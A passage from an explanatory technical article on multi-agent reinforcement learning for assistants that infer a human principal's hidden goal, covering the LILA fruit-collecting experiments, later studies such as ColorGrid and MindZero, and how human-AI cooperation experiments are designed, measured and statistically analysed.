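The best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one. (In the paper and on Woodward and colleagues' project page, V is the argmax of Q. That is a slip, since an argmax is an action and V has to be a number.)

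With two players, there is one Q-value for the pair. It is the sum of a shared value and a separate advantage for each player:

Q = V(oᴾ, hᴾ, oᴬ, hᴬ) + Advᴾ(oᴾ, aᴾ, hᴾ) + Advᴬ(oᴬ, aᴬ, hᴬ)

L = Σ [ r + γ max Q′ − Q ]²

Q′ is the pair's Q-value at the next step, and the maximum is over both players' actions. Each step now has one error for the pair instead of one for each player. The table gives an example in which each player has a lemon within reach. It omits future rewards to keep the numbers simple.

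| Principal | Assistant | Joint reward | V + Advᴾ + Advᴬ |
|---|---|---|---|
| collects its lemon | collects its lemon | 2 | 2 + 0 + 0 |
| collects its lemon | stands still | 1 | 2 + 0 − 1 |
| stands still | collects its lemon | 1 | 2 − 1 + 0 |
| stands still | stands still | 0 | 2 − 1 − 1 |

The sum is exact in every row. When the principal stands still, its advantage term accounts for the missing point. The assistant's term only has to account for what the assistant did, so the assistant no longer has to predict a reward that depends on a move it can't see.

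The shared value also uses the principal's memory, which contains the goal. This doesn't reveal the goal to the assistant, because each player chooses its action from its own advantages alone and the shared value is needed only during training. Because the advantages are added, the program can find each player's best action separately, so it finds the maximum by comparing five actions twice instead of 25 pairs.

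However, the sum assumes that the two players' actions affect the result independently, which Woodward and colleagues acknowledge isn't true in general. This assumption fails when both players can reach the same lemon and no other. The pair then earns 1 if at least one of them goes for it and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the closest fit of the form V + Advᴾ + Advᴬ gives 1.25 when both go, 0.75 when one goes, and 0.25 when neither does. The fit therefore overvalues both players going for the lemon, which wastes a step. The error shrinks once one player nearly always takes the lemon, because the other's move then makes almost no difference to the reward.

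The shared value also does not stop the partner from changing throughout training. Woodward and colleagues claim only that it removes part of the instability.

### From pixels to actions

The network for symbolic grids is small. It has two layers of ten filters, each covering three by three cells, followed by a recurrent layer of 50 units (an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network) and five outputs, one per action. A *filter* is a small pattern detector that the network moves across its input. The image network has larger filters and an extra layer:

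| Stage | What happens | Numbers passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 64 × 64 pixels in three colours | 12,288 |
| First filter layer | 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, moved four pixels at a time | 15 × 15 × 16 = 3,600 |
| Second filter layer | 32 filters of 8 × 8 positions, moved two at a time | 4 × 4 × 32 = 512 |
| Fully connected layer | combines everything found in the image | 256 |
| Goal code | two numbers naming the fruit, for the principal only | 258 for the principal, 256 for the assistant |
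| Recurrent layer | combines the new image with the player's memory | 50 |
| Advantage output | one number per action | 5 |
| Shared value | combines both players' recurrent outputs, during training only | 1 |

(The sizes after the filter layers are right if the network adds no border to the image, but Woodward and colleagues don't say whether it does.) The filter layers and the 256-unit layer set negative outputs to zero. The network turns the five final outputs into advantages by subtracting their "softmax" from each. Woodward and colleagues don't define the term, but it is probably a smooth version of the maximum, which would put the best action's advantage near zero.

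Both players use the same weights up to the 256-unit layer, so what the network learns from the principal's images about how a lemon looks also helps the assistant. The goal code enters after these shared layers. The recurrent layers are separate, so the two players can respond differently to similar images.

Training on images often failed, with the pair's joint reward dropping below 0.1 before the end. The method with the shared value failed in 64% of runs and the independent method in 75%. The comparison is fair because the independent method had the same image layers and lacked only the shared value and the softmax subtraction.

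With the shared value, the failure rate fell from 75% to 64%, so one successful run takes about 2.8 attempts instead of four. Runs with the shared value also failed sooner, after 5.6 hours on average instead of 9.7. Together, these differences reduce the time lost on failed runs from 29 hours per success to roughly 10. Training was still unreliable with the shared value, and the assistants that later played with people presumably came from the runs that succeeded.

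### What each game's rules produced

LILA's first three experiments used symbolic observations, and artificial agents played both parts. Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs for each game. In the first two experiments, they tested the pairs on 100 layouts that hadn't appeared in training.

Experiment 1 is the five-by-five game with shapes, played with and without a penalty of 0.4 for each move the principal makes. The assistant's moves are never penalized. The numbers in brackets are the principal's and the assistant's contributions to the joint reward.

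| Players | Moving is free | Principal pays 0.4 per move |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant receives the goal | 4.9 (2.5 + 2.4) | 4.0 (0.0 + 4.0) |
| Assistant infers the goal | 4.6 (3.3 + 1.3) | 3.6 (0.4 + 3.2) |
| Assistant has no memory | 4.1 (4.1 + 0.0) | 2.0 (0.7 + 1.3) |
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |

When moving carries no penalty, the principal has no reason to wait, so it starts collecting immediately and its first choices reveal the goal. The assistant loses a few steps before it can join in, so the principal contributes 3.3 and the assistant 1.3, instead of nearly equal amounts. An assistant can also add little in this version, because a principal alone already earns 4.0 and a pair in which both know the goal earns only 4.9. The assistant that had to infer the goal added 0.6 of the possible 0.9.

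Because the principal is penalized for each move, it gains 0.6 from an object one step away and 0.2 from an object two steps away, and loses 0.2 on an object three steps away unless there are others on the way. A principal alone therefore earns only 1.2. With an assistant, which moves without penalty, the best plan is for the principal to reveal the goal in as few moves as possible and leave the collecting to the assistant. The trained pairs did this and earned 2.4 of the possible 2.8.

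The principal's share of 0.4 is positive, so on average it gained more from signalling than it lost, probably because it signalled by picking up nearby objects. Not knowing the goal reduced the assistant's share from 4.0 to 3.2. In some rounds the principal never moved, and the assistant inferred the goal from that.

*Training an Interactive Helper*, a short companion paper by Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), uses a simpler game to show how standing still can convey information. The two players are in a row of five cells. Objects of two kinds appear alternately at the right and left ends, and each stays for nine steps. A round lasts 100 steps and contains 20 objects, about half of which count. Each move by the principal carries a penalty of 0.1. Here too, the observations are symbolic, the assistant doesn't know the goal, and no people take part.

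The trained principal collected the first object if it was the right kind and stood still if it wasn't. Either response showed the assistant which kind to collect for the rest of the round. This works because there are only two kinds and standing still carries no penalty. The pair earned 9.29 points out of about 10, compared with 5.99 for a principal alone. Of that 3.30-point gain, 2.55 points came from the principal moving about four times per round instead of 29.

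Training in this game went through three phases. The principal first learned to collect the right objects by itself. Then the players learned to communicate, and both collected. In the end, the principal left nearly everything to the assistant, and even waited for the assistant to cross the row when a good object was right next to the principal. The signal wasn't the best possible, because the principal always collected a good first object when a single step towards it would have been enough.

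In Experiment 2, both players see only the cells next to them, and all ten objects lie along the outer edge of the five-by-five grid. There is again no penalty for moving. Both players start in the centre, where they can see no objects. The assistant gains nothing by heading off alone, since it would lose sight of the principal, whose choices are its only guide to which objects to collect. Any route to the edge leads to objects, so the assistant loses little by walking with the principal until the goal is clear. Once the principal had chosen one kind of object over the other, the assistants collected that kind on their own.

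The pairs earned 4.7, of which 1.9 came from the assistant. This is slightly more than in Experiment 1, where both players could see the whole grid, but the scores aren't comparable because ten objects on sixteen edge cells are easy to collect by walking along the edge. Woodward and colleagues don't give a score for a principal playing this game alone, so the value of the assistant's help is unknown. The evidence for information-seeking comes from the recorded movements.

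Experiment 3 takes place on a small L-shaped grid with a single object, which either counts or doesn't. The players again see only adjacent cells, and each move by the principal carries a penalty of 0.1. In half of the tasks, the assistant also receives the goal, but the principal can't tell which tasks these are. The assistants learned to step into the principal's view when they didn't know the goal. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the object counted. Woodward and colleagues describe this as asking and answering a question.

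We can work out why asking is worthwhile. If half of the objects count, and the principal needs one move to see the object and another to say yes, an answer carries an average penalty of 0.15.

- A pair that never communicates earns 0.25 per round. The assistant collects the right objects when it knows the goal, and otherwise gains nothing on average by guessing.
- A principal that always volunteers the answer raises this to 0.35, but half of its effort goes to an assistant that already knows.
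- A principal that answers only when asked earns the pair 0.425, because asking is free.

The reported joint reward is 0.4 (0.5 from the assistant and −0.1 from the principal), which fits the last case. But with a spread of ±0.1, the score alone doesn't rule out a principal that always volunteers, so the recorded moves are again better evidence. The game has only eight possible tasks, and Woodward and colleagues used the same eight for training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that this exchange can develop, but not that it carries over to new situations.

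### A hidden goal that changes

The goal in LILA's games stays the same throughout a round, but *ColorGrid* (2025) introduced a larger game in which it can change. A leader and a follower move on a 32 × 32 grid, where a tenth of the cells hold blocks in three colours. Collecting a block of the goal colour gives both players a point, and collecting any other block takes a point from both. Whenever a player collects a block, a new one of the same colour appears elsewhere. The goal colour has about a 2% chance of changing at each step, so it changes once every 48 steps on average. In the version with a hidden goal, only the leader knows the current goal colour.

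The observations are symbolic and consist of five grids of yes-or-no entries, one for each colour and one for each player. A trained agent plays the principal, and no people took part. The agents learned with independent PPO, a widely used method in which each agent adjusts its policy directly, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than expected.

In the main experiment, the leader was trained beforehand and then frozen, so that only the follower was still learning. This removes the moving target that LILA's assistants had to deal with. The follower's behaviour depended on what a randomly chosen block was worth:

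| Points for right and wrong blocks | Average for a random block | How often a choice must be right to pay | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and −1 | +0.67 | 20% | to collect every colour |
| +2 and −1 | 0 | 33% | to collect mostly the right colour |
| +1 and −1 | −0.33 | 50% | to collect nothing |

The third column explains much of this. A follower that chooses at random is right a third of the time. When a right block is worth 4, random collecting earns a positive reward on average, and the follower never learned to do better. When a right block is worth 2, random collecting averages zero, so any information from the leader brings an immediate gain. When a right block is worth 1, the follower would have to be right more than half the time for collecting to earn a positive reward. It learned to avoid blocks long before it reached that accuracy, and once it had stopped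 collecting, it could no longer discover that following the leader's choices would increase its reward.

A simple program that went to the nearest block of whatever colour its leader had last collected scored well above every trained follower. The leader's actions therefore contained useful information that the trained followers failed to learn to use. However, the trained followers' results come from a single random seed, and this kind of training can vary a lot between seeds.

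LILA's games fall into the favourable case. With two kinds of object in equal numbers, worth +1 and −1, random collecting scores zero on average, and any clue from the principal immediately improves the assistant's expected score. This may partly explain why LILA's assistants learned to use such clues, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, including the learning method and the size of the grid. The principals differ too. LILA's principal learned alongside an assistant that needed information, while ColorGrid's frozen leader apparently came from games in which both players knew the goal, so it had no reason to signal. This makes it a literal principal in Milli and Dragan's sense.

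ColorGrid's other experiments tested ways to make learning possible when random collecting loses points. Even when both players knew the goal, pairs trained in the ordinary way scored about −1 point per 128-step round. Starting the penalty for wrong blocks at zero and raising it gradually increased the score to 32.8. Also training the network to predict the current goal colour raised it to 48.8, but this second task made almost no difference without the gradual penalty.

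These remedies did not work for a follower that had to infer the goal. A penalty for staying close together got it to explore, but it stopped collecting once it began losing points for wrong blocks. Extra rewards for approaching the right blocks didn't solve the problem either. Starting with a network trained with the goal visible worked better than starting from scratch, and the paper describes this as promising.

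The evidence suggests that the changing goal wasn't to blame. The score was about the same whether the goal never changed or changed with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75% at each step. At 75%, the leader's last pickup is very weak evidence of the current goal, so followers who used the leader's behaviour should have scored higher when the goal never changed. They didn't, so they probably weren't using it in either case.

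*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives some reason for optimism. In its game, agents must visit goal cells in a hidden order and lose points for mistakes, while an expert who knows how to find the order plays alongside them. No training run solved the task with plain PPO. Agents learned from the expert when they also had to predict or reconstruct their observations. They waited while the expert explored and took the penalties, then followed when it was safe. ColorGrid's network is adapted from the one in this paper, which was built for pixel input.

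### Partial answers since ColorGrid

Nobody appears to have published a solution to ColorGrid's hardest version, or an image-based version of the game. Researchers have made progress on separate parts of the problem.

A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes training goal inference separately from action in a game where a leader is hungry or thirsty and a follower can bring food or water. The follower would first predict the leader's goal from the leader's actions, then use that prediction as an input to its own policy. The expected benefit is faster learning, but the paper reports no results.

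*Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021) had already tested a related setup with artificial partners. Before helping, the assistant was given part of a recording of its partner acting alone, so the partner could not have adapted its behaviour to an assistant. During training, the assistant's network came to group these recordings by goal without being explicitly trained to. But when the network was trained end to end, the results varied considerably with the random seed.

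*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the separation using images. In its game, a simulated person on a ten-by-ten grid wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, which makes 28 possible goals. The goal is hidden and doesn't change. A multimodal language model (one that accepts both images and text) receives a picture of the grid with the person's path drawn on it, written rules and a list of the objects. The model outputs two candidate goals with a probability for each, and a conventional planning program then moves the assistant.

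The model is trained without labels for the correct goal. A planner calculates how likely the person's moves would be under each goal the model suggests, and the model earns more reward when it gives high probability to goals that explain the moves well. A bonus for keeping both candidate goals open discourages early certainty. In effect, this trains the model to approximate Bayes' rule.

With help from the larger of two trained models, the simulated person finished 24.5% faster, taking about 20% less time. The same model without this training gave no speed-up. Neither did GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, two much larger general-purpose models that have since been superseded. Their guesses changed so often that the assistant kept turning around and never picked anything up.

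However, the comparison favours the trained models, because only they were told that the person always starts with the nearest object. This is true of the simulated person by design. The test covered only 20 layouts, and a program played the person. Zhang and colleagues also ran a household test with 12 people, but in that test the model received text instead of images. Still, the simulated person followed fixed rules and never trained with the assistant, so the two could not have developed a private code.

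*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) deals with goals that change. Its robot helps a cook who chooses from up to 30 recipes and may switch to another halfway through. The robot tracks which sets of the cook's past actions could belong together. When none of these sets fits a known recipe, it concludes that the goal has changed and works out which earlier steps are still useful. The robot prefers to do steps that many recipes share. Since no step can be repeated, the cook is left with more distinctive steps, which reveal the new recipe sooner. In cooking tests, this method found the new goal faster than three other prediction methods.

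The robot in that study receives a full symbolic description of the kitchen, a list of all recipes, and many of the ways to cook them. ColorGrid's follower has no such list and has to discover that the leader's pickups carry information. The copying program shows that a designer who knows the rules can easily build this in, so planning with built-in knowledge doesn't show whether an assistant can learn the same thing from reward.

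### Signals that only one partner knows

In LILA's tests, the layouts were new but the principal was the one the assistant had trained with. A high score therefore shows that the assistant can interpret that principal's behavior. In the theory's terms, the artificial principal has become the assistant's model of the human, which may be wrong.

The rules of the game limit how strange the signals can become. A principal that picked up a plum to mean "lemons" would lose a point each time, so the most natural signal also loses the fewest points. But actions that lose no points can take on any meaning, as long as both players learn it together.

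This happened in at least two of LILA's games. In Experiment 2, where the players can't see any objects at first, the two usually took their first step in the same direction every time, but the direction differed between training runs. If all four directions are equally common, partners from different runs would step in different directions three quarters of the time. A quarter of the time, they would walk in opposite directions and lose sight of each other. In Experiment 3, the assistant's move into the principal's view was a question early in the round but meant nothing later. An assistant that already knew the object was bad sometimes wandered into view later in the round, and the principal ignored it. A person would have no way of knowing that the move's meaning depended on when it happened.

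Standing still is probably the riskiest signal to use with people. In the five-cell game, it means the first object is the wrong kind. Someone who spent the first nine steps finding the right keys would send that message by accident, and the assistant might then go after the wrong objects. The trained principal sometimes signaled again after the assistant made a mistake, so a person might be able to correct the error, but nobody tested this.

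*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) starts from the premise that agents trained purely in simulation learn artificial conventions that fail with real people. The paper still treats this as an open problem, seven years after LILA. More rounds with the same artificial principal can't reveal such a failure, because that principal follows the conventions too. Woodward and colleagues measured how much this mattered in the fruit game by giving the principal's controls to people who had taken no part in the training.

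## How experiments with human partners are designed and scored

When a person replaces the trained policy that controls the principal, the joint reward depends on the assistant's trained policy and on the person's skill at the game, how many rounds they have already played, and whether they are paying attention. Experimenters have to separate the assistant's contribution from these human factors, mostly by choosing the right comparison.

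### Comparisons and the errors they guard against

In a *between-subjects* design, each participant plays under one condition, so one group may happen to contain better players. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant plays under every condition and is compared with themselves, which can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. For example, if people's scores under two conditions correlate at 0.8 because good players do well in both, ten people who play under both conditions give as precise an estimate of the difference as two separate groups of fifty people each.

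When each participant tries every condition, improvement through practice can distort the comparison. In the Minecraft experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, each of 16 participants built the same structure five times. After a solo practice round, they built it alone, with each of two artificial assistants, and with a human expert. The participants could see the goal structure, but the assistants couldn't. Laidlaw and colleagues randomised the order of these four conditions because, if everyone had done the unassisted round first, any speed gained through repetition would have looked like help from the assistants. The practice round also kept the period of fastest learning, when people are still finding the right keys, out of the comparison.

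Random order balances learning only on average, and it can't stop one condition from affecting the next. Someone who has just played with a capable assistant may wait for help that the next one doesn't give. A between-subjects design avoids this problem but needs more participants.

The unassisted baseline shows what the person would have achieved without help. In LILA's game with shapes, for example, a principal alone earned most of the trained pair's score. The human expert shows how much help someone can give when they also have to work out the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues recruited an experienced Minecraft player who was not a co-author and so had less of a stake in the result. But this was only one expert, and another might have helped more.

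The agent's speed should also be limited, because in a real-time game a program can choose a new action on every frame, far faster than a person can. An assistant might raise the score through quick movement alone, even if it infers the goal slowly. A common remedy is a *frame-skip*. With a frame-skip of five, the agent makes a new decision only on every fifth frame. The person's internet connection also matters, since a delay of a few frames makes a good player look clumsy.

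People may also play differently if they believe their partner is a program. Some will test it, and others will stop trying to be understood. Participants in the Minecraft experiment received no information about their three assistants, including whether they differed. They could still guess whether an assistant was a program, and a human player's movements may reveal that the player is human.

### The measures

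Most of the measures in use come from the game's log. The table gives a formula for each and one way it can mislead.

| Measure | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reward | R = Rᴾ + Rᴬ | one strong player can make up for a useless partner |
| Reward by player | Rᴾ and Rᴬ separately | the player who takes the last step gets all the credit |
| Assistant's share of the goal | (Cᴬ − Dᴬ) / N | the work may not have saved the person anything |
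| Relative human actions | Aᴾ with assistant / Aᴾ alone | the number also falls when people give up |
| Speedup | (T alone / T with assistant) − 1 | a faster round may have a worse result |
| Rate of wrong goal inference | W / K | an assistant that never acts has a rate of zero |

Rᴾ and Rᴬ are the rewards, including any penalties, from the principal's and the assistant's actions. N is the number of parts in the finished goal, such as the blocks of a house. Cᴬ is the number of correct parts the assistant added, and Dᴬ is the number of correct parts it removed. An assistant that places 40 of 100 blocks correctly but removes 10 correct blocks the person placed has a share of 30%. Aᴾ is the number of actions the person took, and T is the time until the goal was complete. W is the number of rounds, out of K, in which the assistant acted on the wrong goal.

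Speedup is easy to misread. An assistant that cuts the time from 100 seconds to 80 gives a speedup of 25% but saves only 20% of the time. Averaging speedups across people can also mislead. If one person goes from 100 seconds to 50 and another from 50 to 100, their speedups are 100% and −50%, which average to 25% even though their total time is unchanged. Averaging the logarithms of the time ratios avoids this, because a doubling and a halving then cancel out.

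To measure how often an assistant infers the wrong goal, researchers must decide what counts as acting on a goal. Woodward and colleagues counted the rounds in which the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Under that rule, an assistant that collected one plum and then switched to lemons would not count as wrong, and neither would one that stood still. Researchers should therefore also report the share of rounds in which the assistant did anything useful.

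### Two assistants with the same score

An invented example shows why one measure isn't enough. Ten lemons lie four moves apart along a circular path. Both players start at the same point on the path, four moves from the nearest lemon in either direction. Each player makes one move per second, and the round ends when all the lemons are gone. A person playing alone would walk round the path and collect the tenth lemon after 40 moves.

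Assistant A infers that lemons count and sets off in the other direction. The two players each collect five lemons and finish after 20 moves. Assistant B makes the same inference but walks just ahead of the person and takes every other lemon, starting with the first. The person collects the rest and walks the full 40 moves to reach the last one.

| | Alone | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
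| Reward by player (person + assistant) | 10 + 0 | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Assistant's share of the goal | – | 50% | 50% |
| Relative human actions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speedup | – | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong goal inference | – | 0% | 0% |

Assistant A halves the person's effort. Assistant B takes over half of the pickups but saves the person no effort. The joint reward, each player's reward and the assistant's share of the goal are the same with both assistants, so only a comparison with the person's solo round distinguishes them.

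A time limit would change this. If the round stopped after 20 seconds, the person would collect five lemons alone, ten together with A, and five together with B. The joint reward reflects saved effort when the number of steps is limited, as in the ten-step fruit game, but it may not in a game that runs until the work is done.

### CoGrid and the Multi-User Gymnasium

A score can stay level while who does what changes, as happened in a demonstration published in April 2026. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes two tools for running experiments with human partners. CoGrid is a library for building grid games. The Multi-User Gymnasium lets people play games in a web browser, with each other or with trained agents, and handles the waiting rooms, random ordering and questionnaires. Researchers can use the same CoGrid code for training and for the experiment,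 so people play the game the agent learned. The Multi-User Gymnasium doesn't yet let players send each other messages, but hidden-goal games usually forbid that anyway.

For their demonstration, McDonald and Gonzalez rebuilt a kitchen from *Overcooked*, a cooking game that researchers often use to study cooperation. Two chefs put onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both players know the task, so neither has to infer a goal. The agent, trained by self-play, received a symbolic description of the kitchen, while its human partners saw a picture. Of the 29 people recruited online to play with the agent, 23 remained after exclusions, and each played 20 rounds. Before the first round, they waited in a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds, as if the program were finding them a human partner. In a separate study, 18 pairs of people played the same game.

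The pairs of people improved steadily. The human-AI pairs showed no significant change over the 20 rounds, but the person delivered a growing share of the dishes. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people probably kept learning, but that the agent's skill masked this because it could do most of the work itself. Two copies of the agent, with a frame-skip of five, delivered about 7.5 dishes per round, far more than the human-AI pairs, so the human-AI score didn't stay flat because it had reached the maximum possible in the kitchen.

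It's less clear what the growing share means. Delivery is the last step of a long job, but whoever carried a dish to the counter got credit for the whole dish. People seemed to prefer delivering to fetching onions, so they may have swapped tasks with the agent. Determining whether they did more work or only different work would require counting every onion and plate and comparing the person's moves with a solo round, which the study didn't include. The results are best read as a proof of concept, which is how McDonald and Gonzalez present them.

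Their exclusion rule would need care in a hidden-goal game. They removed people who were inactive at least 97.5% of the time or who left the web page for 90% of a round, which is sensible for paid participants who may stop playing. But in some of LILA's games, the principal did best by standing still and letting the assistant collect, so a similar rule there could remove the people for whom the assistant worked well.

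Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, directly measured the gap between score and cooperation. They, too, used Overcooked with a task known to both players. Thirty-six people, five of them in a pilot, played with four kinds of trained agent. The study counted *interdependencies*, cases where one player's action enables a later action by the other, such as putting an onion on a counter for the partner to pick up. This one is constructive if the onion ends up in the soup and the players aren't just passing it back and forth.

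The reward and the number of constructive interdependencies had a correlation of 0.81 in a kitchen where neither chef could make soup alone, but only 0.19 in a kitchen where each chef could. A high reward in the second kitchen could therefore come from two chefs who ignored each other. People often tried to cooperate there anyway, but the agents failed to act on 70% to 98% of the interdependencies that people started, depending on the kind of agent, compared with 37% to 41% in the first kitchen.

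However, an assistant can be helpful even with few interdependencies. Assistant A on the circular path never hands anything over, so its count is zero, the same as assistant B's. The players in a fruit game depend on each other through information about the goal, which a count of objects passed between them doesn't measure.

### What participants say

The log also omits effort that involves no recorded action, such as working out what the assistant is about to do. Researchers use workload questionnaires to try to measure this effort. In the best known, NASA's Task Load Index, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The separate ratings are worth reporting because an overall score can combine very different kinds of effort, as it did in Merker and colleagues' robot study.

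Participants rate *fluency*, or how smoothly the two partners worked together. The game log provides a related measure, idle time, which is the time one player spends waiting. Participants also rate *trust*, or whether they found the system reliable enough to depend on. A high trust rating doesn't by itself show that the assistant works well, because people can also trust one that often gets the goal wrong.

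A new pair of questionnaires, from April 2026, deals with cooperation itself. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, tested them on 409 people in three studies, using ratings from 1 to 6. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items about the partner, which fall roughly into three groups:

- Five are about communication. They ask whether the agent conveyed its status, made its aims clear, kept the person informed, adapted its communication to the situation, and pointed out what mattered most.
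- Five are about responsiveness. They ask whether it knew enough about the person's goals, could take or hand over the initiative, reacted to guidance, let the person influence how it proceeded, and used information the person shared.
- Four are about competence. They ask whether it noticed difficulties, tried to solve problems, and was predictable and dependable.

The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items in three parts. The Team part covers whether the person and the agent were a team, worked towards a goal together and supported each other. The Self part covers whether the person contributed, supported the agent and put their own goals aside for it. The Partner part covers the same three things about the agent.

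The usual reliability figure, *Cronbach's alpha*, measures how well the answers to a scale's items agree. For *k* items with equal variance and an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

| Scale | Items | Lowest and highest α | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity | 14 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.93 |
| Teaming Perception, all items | 9 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.88 |
| Team part | 3 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.91 |
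| Partner part | 3 | 0.63–0.95 | 0.77 |
| Self part | 3 | 0.37–0.78 | 0.55 |

Alpha rises with the number of items, so these figures aren't directly comparable. By the formula, an alpha of 0.93 for 14 items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.49. For the three Team items, an alpha of 0.91 implies an average correlation of 0.77, so people answer them almost as if they were one question. The Self part is weak, with an implied correlation of about 0.29.

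In the first study, 94 students played the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which the goal wasn't hidden, with three partners: a person, a program with rules derived from human play, and an agent trained by playing with that program. On the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, the person averaged 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the trained agent 2.4. In the second study, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot. In the third, 133 drivers of electric cars rated a trip planner on the same scale.

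The Hanabi players learned whether their partner was human after playing but before filling in the questionnaires, so this knowledge could have affected their ratings but not their play. The gap between 4.1 and 3.7 may partly reflect what people think of programs in general. The much larger gap between 3.7 and 2.4 can't come from knowing whether the partner was human, because both of those partners were artificial.

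Participants rated themselves as cooperative whoever they played with. The Self part of the Teaming Perception Scale stayed between 4.5 and 4.7 for all three partners, while the Partner part fell from 4.4 for the human partner to 2.4 for the trained agent. An experimenter who wants to know how much a participant contributed should therefore count actions rather than rely on self-ratings.

The ratings have not yet been tested against performance. Attig and colleagues compared them only with other ratings, and list task performance and error rates as things to check next. Perceived Cooperativity correlated at 0.74 on average with how competent people found the partner, and at 0.66 with how trustworthy they found the system. Since people gave all these answers in one sitting, a general liking or dislike for the partner would raise every correlation.

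Some items also fit hidden-goal games poorly. Items about putting one's own goals aside mean little when both players share a reward, and they caused trouble in Hanabi for the same reason. The item on whether the agent knew enough about the person's goals comes closest to goal inference, but it measures the person's impression, and an assistant can leave a good impression by guessing right once. Attig and colleagues recommend piloting the scales on a small group and considering dropping items that people can't answer with confidence.

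### People and agents are both samples

Suppose ten people each play the fruit game once alone and once with an assistant. Their joint reward is 0.6 higher on average with the assistant, and the standard deviation of the ten differences is 1.0. The standard error is 1.0/√10, or about 0.32. A 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from about −0.1 to 1.3, so the results are consistent with no effect or with a gain about twice the observed average. With forty people and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.9.

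Playing more rounds with each person averages out luck within a round, but the sample is still only ten people. Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If the assistant infers the right goal with all ten, its true error rate could still be 26%, because an assistant with that rate would make no mistakes with ten people about one time in twenty.

The agent is a sample as well. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and separate runs can produce assistants with different habits, as Woodward and colleagues found with LILA. If *n* people play with *m* separately trained agents, and particular people and agents don't suit each other unusually well or badly, the standard error is roughly

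√(σ²people / n + σ²agents / m)

Take a standard deviation of 1.0 between people, as before, and suppose that it is 0.5 between training runs:

| People | Trained agents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.35 |

Here, adding four training runs reduces the uncertainty more than adding ninety participants. An experiment with a single agent can't measure how much agents vary, so it leaves out this part of the uncertainty. The interval from −0.1 to 1.3 applies only to that one assistant, and an interval for the training method would have to be wider.

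Results also depend on which training run is tested. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), another Overcooked study, trained agents with five seeds and had people play with the best saved version. This is reasonable if a designer would make the same selection before releasing a product. But when scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so testing only that run can overstate the method's typical performance. The difference could be large for LILA's image-based training, where most runs failed.

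Even with enough people and agents, a result may hold only for games of the same kind. Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 54 experiments in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* and found that the most common arrangement was one person playing a game with one AI system. They sorted the teams by features such as who leads and how much the partners depend on each other, found five main types, and questioned whether findings from one type apply to another. By their criteria, collecting fruit is probably pooled work, where each player adds to the result separately. A kitchen where one chef must pass onions to the other is sequential, because one player must act first.

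## The fruit-collecting experiment with human principals

Woodward and colleagues ran the fruit game with people in 2019, as the last of LILA's four experiments. Ten people unfamiliar with the research played the principal, each paired with a different trained assistant, so the experiment sampled both people and training runs. Each person played 20 rounds with the assistant and 20 alone, and the setting they played first was chosen at random. In total, there were 200 scored rounds with an assistant and 200 without.

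The assistants had finished training by then, and they still started each round with an empty memory. The person could remember earlier rounds and adapt to the assistant's habits.

### What the players saw, and who won collisions

The person and the assistant both had the overhead view described earlier, which the assistant received as raw pixels. The view reaches about two cells in each direction, so it covers all 25 cells from the centre of the grid, 15 from the middle of an edge, and 9 from a corner. The assistant may therefore lose sight of the person if it moves away to collect its own fruit, but if it stays close, it competes with the person for the same fruit.

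The two published collision rules conflict, since one favours the principal and the other cancels the person's move. This matters because of how the assistants were trained. If the artificial principal always won a contested cell, it lost nothing when an assistant went for the same fruit, so the assistants had little reason to keep out of its way. If the game with people followed the written instructions, the same habit would waste the person's steps. The scores show no sign of this problem, since people collected slightly more alongside the assistants than the artificial principals did.

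### The scores

The table gives the average reward per round, with the standard deviation between players or pairs.

| Players | Joint reward | Principal's part | Assistant's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial principal and assistant | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 2.0 ± 0.2 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 2.9 ± 0.3 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
| Artificial principal alone | 3.9 ± 0.1 | 3.9 ± 0.1 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 ± 0.3 | 3.8 ± 0.3 | – |

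People and the assistant together scored 0.4 more than people alone. The assistant contributed 1.3, but the person's own collecting fell by 0.9, from 3.8 to 2.9, so over two thirds of the assistant's contribution replaced reward that the person would have earned anyway. The proportion was similar with the artificial principal, where the assistant contributed 2.0 and the pair gained 0.7.

About five of the ten fruits count in an average round, so a person playing alone earned roughly three quarters of the maximum, which left the assistants little room to improve the score. They closed about a third of the gap to the maximum for people and nearly two thirds for the artificial principals.

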